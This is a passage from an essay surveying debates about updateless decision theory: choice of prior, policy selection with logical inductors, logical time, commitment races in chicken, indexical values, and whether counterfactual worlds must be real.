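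This is a consistent defence of CDT, but it makes the advice depend on whether two choices occur at the same time. EDT avoids that in Newcomb Insurance. One-boxing and betting on "right" has the highest expected value of the four combinations, and an EDT agent chooses it whether she decides once or twice. But EDT has its own conflict between plans and acts when the agent can look into the box. UDT1.1 removes both conflicts by treating every sequence as a single choice of policy. Schwarz would object that this assumes control over later acts that the agent doesn't have.

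### Whose prior, and from before what?

An agent who judges every policy from one prior needs to know which prior to use. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, writes that supporters of UDT disagree about this. In the strongest form of updatelessness, he writes, an agent keeps every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, given the chance. He thinks the original view was that this time should be as early as possible, even before the agent existed, because others may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. Such an agent would choose its policy knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

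Wyeth's main objection is that a prior may be mistaken. Bayesians who start with different reasonable priors tend to agree eventually, because evidence outweighs their starting points, but an updateless agent can fail to reach this agreement. UDT gives the same results as updating when a possible world doesn't depend on her output, as with Dai's urn, but if the world does depend on it, the weight she first gave that world never shrinks. Suppose her prior gives a one-in-a-million chance that there is a being who pays $1 billion to anyone whose policy is to burn $100 after reading a newspaper proof that no such being exists. The policy has an expected payoff of about $1,000 and costs about $100, so she burns the money every time she reads the proof.

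An agent could start from a later prior that includes at least the basic facts about the world. Wyeth asks why she shouldn't then make her commitments at that moment, and answers that no real agent could think through every possible commitment at once, so UDT lets her work out each one when she needs it. But she then has to decide how much of her present knowledge to set aside. She may find that she would have committed to giving in to threats if she keeps the knowledge that people often threaten her, or to something foolish if she sets aside too much.

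Wyeth suggests that an agent use EDT to choose its commitments, drawing on everything it knows at the time. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well in the Newcomb-like problems it foresees, and it can use the mathematics it has already learned. Wyeth describes it as roughly equivalent to the policy-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues. The comparison is loose because their agent can't bind herself, so she has to avoid looking into the box. An agent who can rewrite herself could look and still take one box.

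Son of EDT replaces UDT's prior with a temporal primitive, since its behaviour depends on when it makes its commitments. If Omega tosses the coin for a counterfactual mugging before then, and the agent knows the result when it commits, it keeps its $100. Yudkowsky had objected to the same kind of dependence in Drescher's proposal. Wyeth concedes that an agent free to rewrite itself at the moment of its creation would know as little as an updateless one. EDT also doesn't "tile", meaning that an EDT agent may choose successors that follow a different rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT do tile.

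### An order among mathematical facts

The difficulty is worse for mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the parity of a distant digit of π. Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying looks as good as it does with a real coin. An agent who has computed the digit and includes it in her prior sees no benefit in paying. Dai's 2009 and 2010 versions of UDT are updateless about observations but not about calculations, so they need another rule for this case.

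Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a decision procedure that uses a logical inductor, which runs in steps and revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences as it proves more theorems. At an early step, it might assign a probability of about one half to a particular digit of pi being even, and at a later step, a probability near zero or one.

Demski's agent stops the inductor early and uses its probabilities at that point to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later, better-informed state and returns an act. So the early state serves as a prior and the later state as an observation.

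In the mugging with a digit of π, let q be the early probability that the digit has the parity on which Omega asks for money. A policy of paying then gains

(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100

compared with refusing, which is positive if q is below about 0.99. The agent pays unless the inductor has nearly settled the digit before she chooses her policy. The method also helps when the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can compute which policy she chose at the early step, her best policy is to take one box, even though she will later be able to work out what the prediction was. She also refuses to pay in response to the termite letter.

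Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because nothing determines how early the early step should be. An earlier step makes the agent updateless about easier calculations, but her beliefs at that stage are wilder. A reader asked why one shouldn't use a still earlier step to decide how to use the early one, and the same question could be repeated indefinitely. Once the agent has chosen a policy, she can't reconsider it after further thought unless the policy allows her to.

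The method also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. The agent occasionally acts at random as an experiment, to learn from the result. She wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up if she crosses only as an experiment. If she could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, she would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would blow up. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem proves that the $10 is worthless. Choosing an earlier step only delays this proof.

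Demski takes policy selection as a sign that there may be no single correct set of logical counterfactuals. The agent has only conditional probabilities, which depend on how much she has computed. This supports the evidential reading of UDT, but it also means that what she conditions on depends on a position in a sequence of steps.

Demski's *Logical Time* turns this sequence into a general, deliberately informal idea. A chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move. Her actual move depends on the imagined game, so it is later in logical time, even though nobody played that game. A predictor tries to be later in logical time than the choice it predicts. In a simple model, one fact comes before another if a theorem prover proves it first, for example because its proof is shorter.

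Mathematical truths have no dates, but a reasoner works out some before others, and the order varies between reasoners. Slepnev's point about proof lengths applies here too, since a change of axioms can make one proof longer than another. A predictor with stronger axioms may find a short proof of what an agent will do, while the agent, using weaker axioms, sees the prediction as an earlier fact that her choice can't affect. Logical inductors reduce this problem because they learn to predict what stronger systems would prove. They can also forecast agents with much more computing power by learning from similar cases, though these forecasts can always be wrong.

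### Racing to decide first

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if they crash, they get −10 each. A driver who sees that the other can't turn her steering wheel will swerve, so each would like to commit first. Between agents who predict each other by reasoning, committing first means being earlier in logical time. A driver who decides to go straight without first working out what the other will do leaves the other to adapt.

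Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses what happens when both sides reason this way. He warns that agents who choose only by expected consequences, and don't care, for example, whether someone's malice created the options they face, want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. Suppose each driver, knowing little about the other, thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will give way to a fixed policy of going straight. That policy is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 to her, compared with 1 for giving way, so both drivers adopt it and crash.

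Being updateless doesn't prevent this, because choosing a policy from an early prior has the same effect as making an early commitment. Exact copies would be safe, since each could see that if it went straight, the other would too. The danger is greatest between agents who differ, and in 2009 Dai doubted that logical correlations between such agents would be strong enough for cooperation. An agent who always waited to learn what others had decided would avoid the race, but would give way to everyone who committed first.

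When Dai listed races of this kind among UDT's problems in 2023, one researcher replied that no theory can do best in every game. An agent following any sensible theory swerves for a rock that is certain to go straight, so the rock gets 3. Two agents who follow the same theory in the same position should do equally well against each other, so they can get at most 2 each. The rock therefore does better against a follower of the theory than another follower would. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory. He had been puzzled that a CDT agent can have good reason not to adopt UDT.

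Some hope that agents could agree to reward whoever plays their part in a fair joint outcome, so that nobody gains by committing early to demand more than a fair share. This would require them to agree on what is fair. By 2019 Demski had concluded, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, that UDT lacks the conceptual tools for coordination among several agents. Some had hoped that UDT agents would cooperate because each treats its own cooperation as evidence about the others, but he thought this had not worked out, and he connected the failure with UDT's trouble with logical uncertainty.

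### Values that refer to oneself and now

The first of the seven entries in Dai's 2023 list is indexical values. Dai says they are not reflectively consistent, meaning an agent who has them would want to change them. Suppose a selfish agent is about to become one of two copies, and each copy will have a button that gives its owner $10 and costs the other copy $30. Before the copying, she doesn't know which copy she will be, so she wants neither copy to press. Afterwards, each copy knows which one it is, and a selfish copy that follows CDT presses its button. If she could edit her values before the copying, she would make each copy care about the other.

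UDT never faces this conflict, because its utility function doesn't refer to "me". It doesn't refer to "now" either. Someone facing a painful operation may wish it were already over, even if that meant it had lasted longer. But a utility function over complete histories ranks the history with the longer operation as worse.

The researcher who used the example of the rock thinks that a rational agent should outgrow indexical values. On this view, a conflict between copies is like a conflict between someone's present and future selves when she gives extra weight to whatever is near in time. This may describe human psychology accurately, but the copies or the selves should be able to negotiate a compromise and act as one agent. That explains why an agent might give up indexical values before a conflict arises. Someone who is already the copy that gains has less reason to give them up, because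 UDT requires her to ignore the fact that matters to her.

Dai's list also includes reasoning about one's own location. UDT turns the choice between SIA and SSA into a question of preference, as in the absent-minded driver's bets, and Dai asks whether this is right and where the preferences would come from. He also finds game theory more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. The remaining entries are commitment races in logical time, the lone CDT agent who profits among UDT agents, people's lack of access to their own source code, and how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

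### Do other possibilities have to be real?

Someone who pays Omega after seeing heads gives up money for a possibility that her evidence rules out. Schmied, in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, argues that paying makes sense only with some account of what exists. He imagines that someone blackmails an AI the moment it is created, before it has had time to commit to anything. A policy of refusing prevents most blackmail, but this AI already faces it, and refusing now will leave it worse off.

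Schmied sees three ways to justify the AI's refusal. There may be other branches of reality in which refusing keeps blackmailers away. There may instead be only one reality, in which refusing makes it the case that the blackmail never happened. Or the AI may be an abstract computation that determines both the blackmailer's prediction and the physical machine's behavior. Schmied is sympathetic to such views, but he thinks that supporters of FDT usually leave them unstated and then argue with critics about the meaning of "rational". In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a summary of his series, he adds that ordinary reasons for making commitments support the practical recommendations, and that only the full theory needs the metaphysics.

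Several readers disagreed. One said that a person can rate acts by whether they belong to the best strategy without believing in other realities, just as she can use probabilities without believing that every possible outcome occurs somewhere. Another compared refusal to folding in poker when the best mixed strategy calls for it, even if raising would be more profitable this time. Schmied answered that poker players usually play many hands, so a reputation for folding at the right rate can benefit them. He accepted that probability involves a little metaphysics but thought that making one's own situation impossible involves far more.

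Dai replied that his 2009 post had been explicit about its metaphysics. It took Tegmark's multiverse as the default, but also allowed that an agent might have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically. This weakens Schmied's claim as applied to UDT, because UDT's utility function can give weight to a world program without any claim that someone lives there. Schmied regards that as a formal trick, because he doubts that people care about things they don't, at some level, believe to be real. But his doubt is about human motives, and an artificial agent could have whatever utility function its designers gave it.

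Neither reply helps much with mathematics. Dai said that if all possible worlds exist, there is an obvious reason not to discard the ones an agent doesn't observe. But a world in which an even digit of π is odd is not a possible world, and saying that it exists seems to make no sense. Schmied suggested treating a calculation as one more observation, which might be mistaken. The agent who finds that the digit is even could then be a deluded version of herself in a world where it is odd. Another reader pointed out that when Omega predicts her, it can show a simulated agent a coin that landed the other way, but a simulated agent who computes the digit in her head will get the true answer. Omega would have to falsify that part of her thinking and leave the rest intact, and nobody has a principled way to say which part that is.
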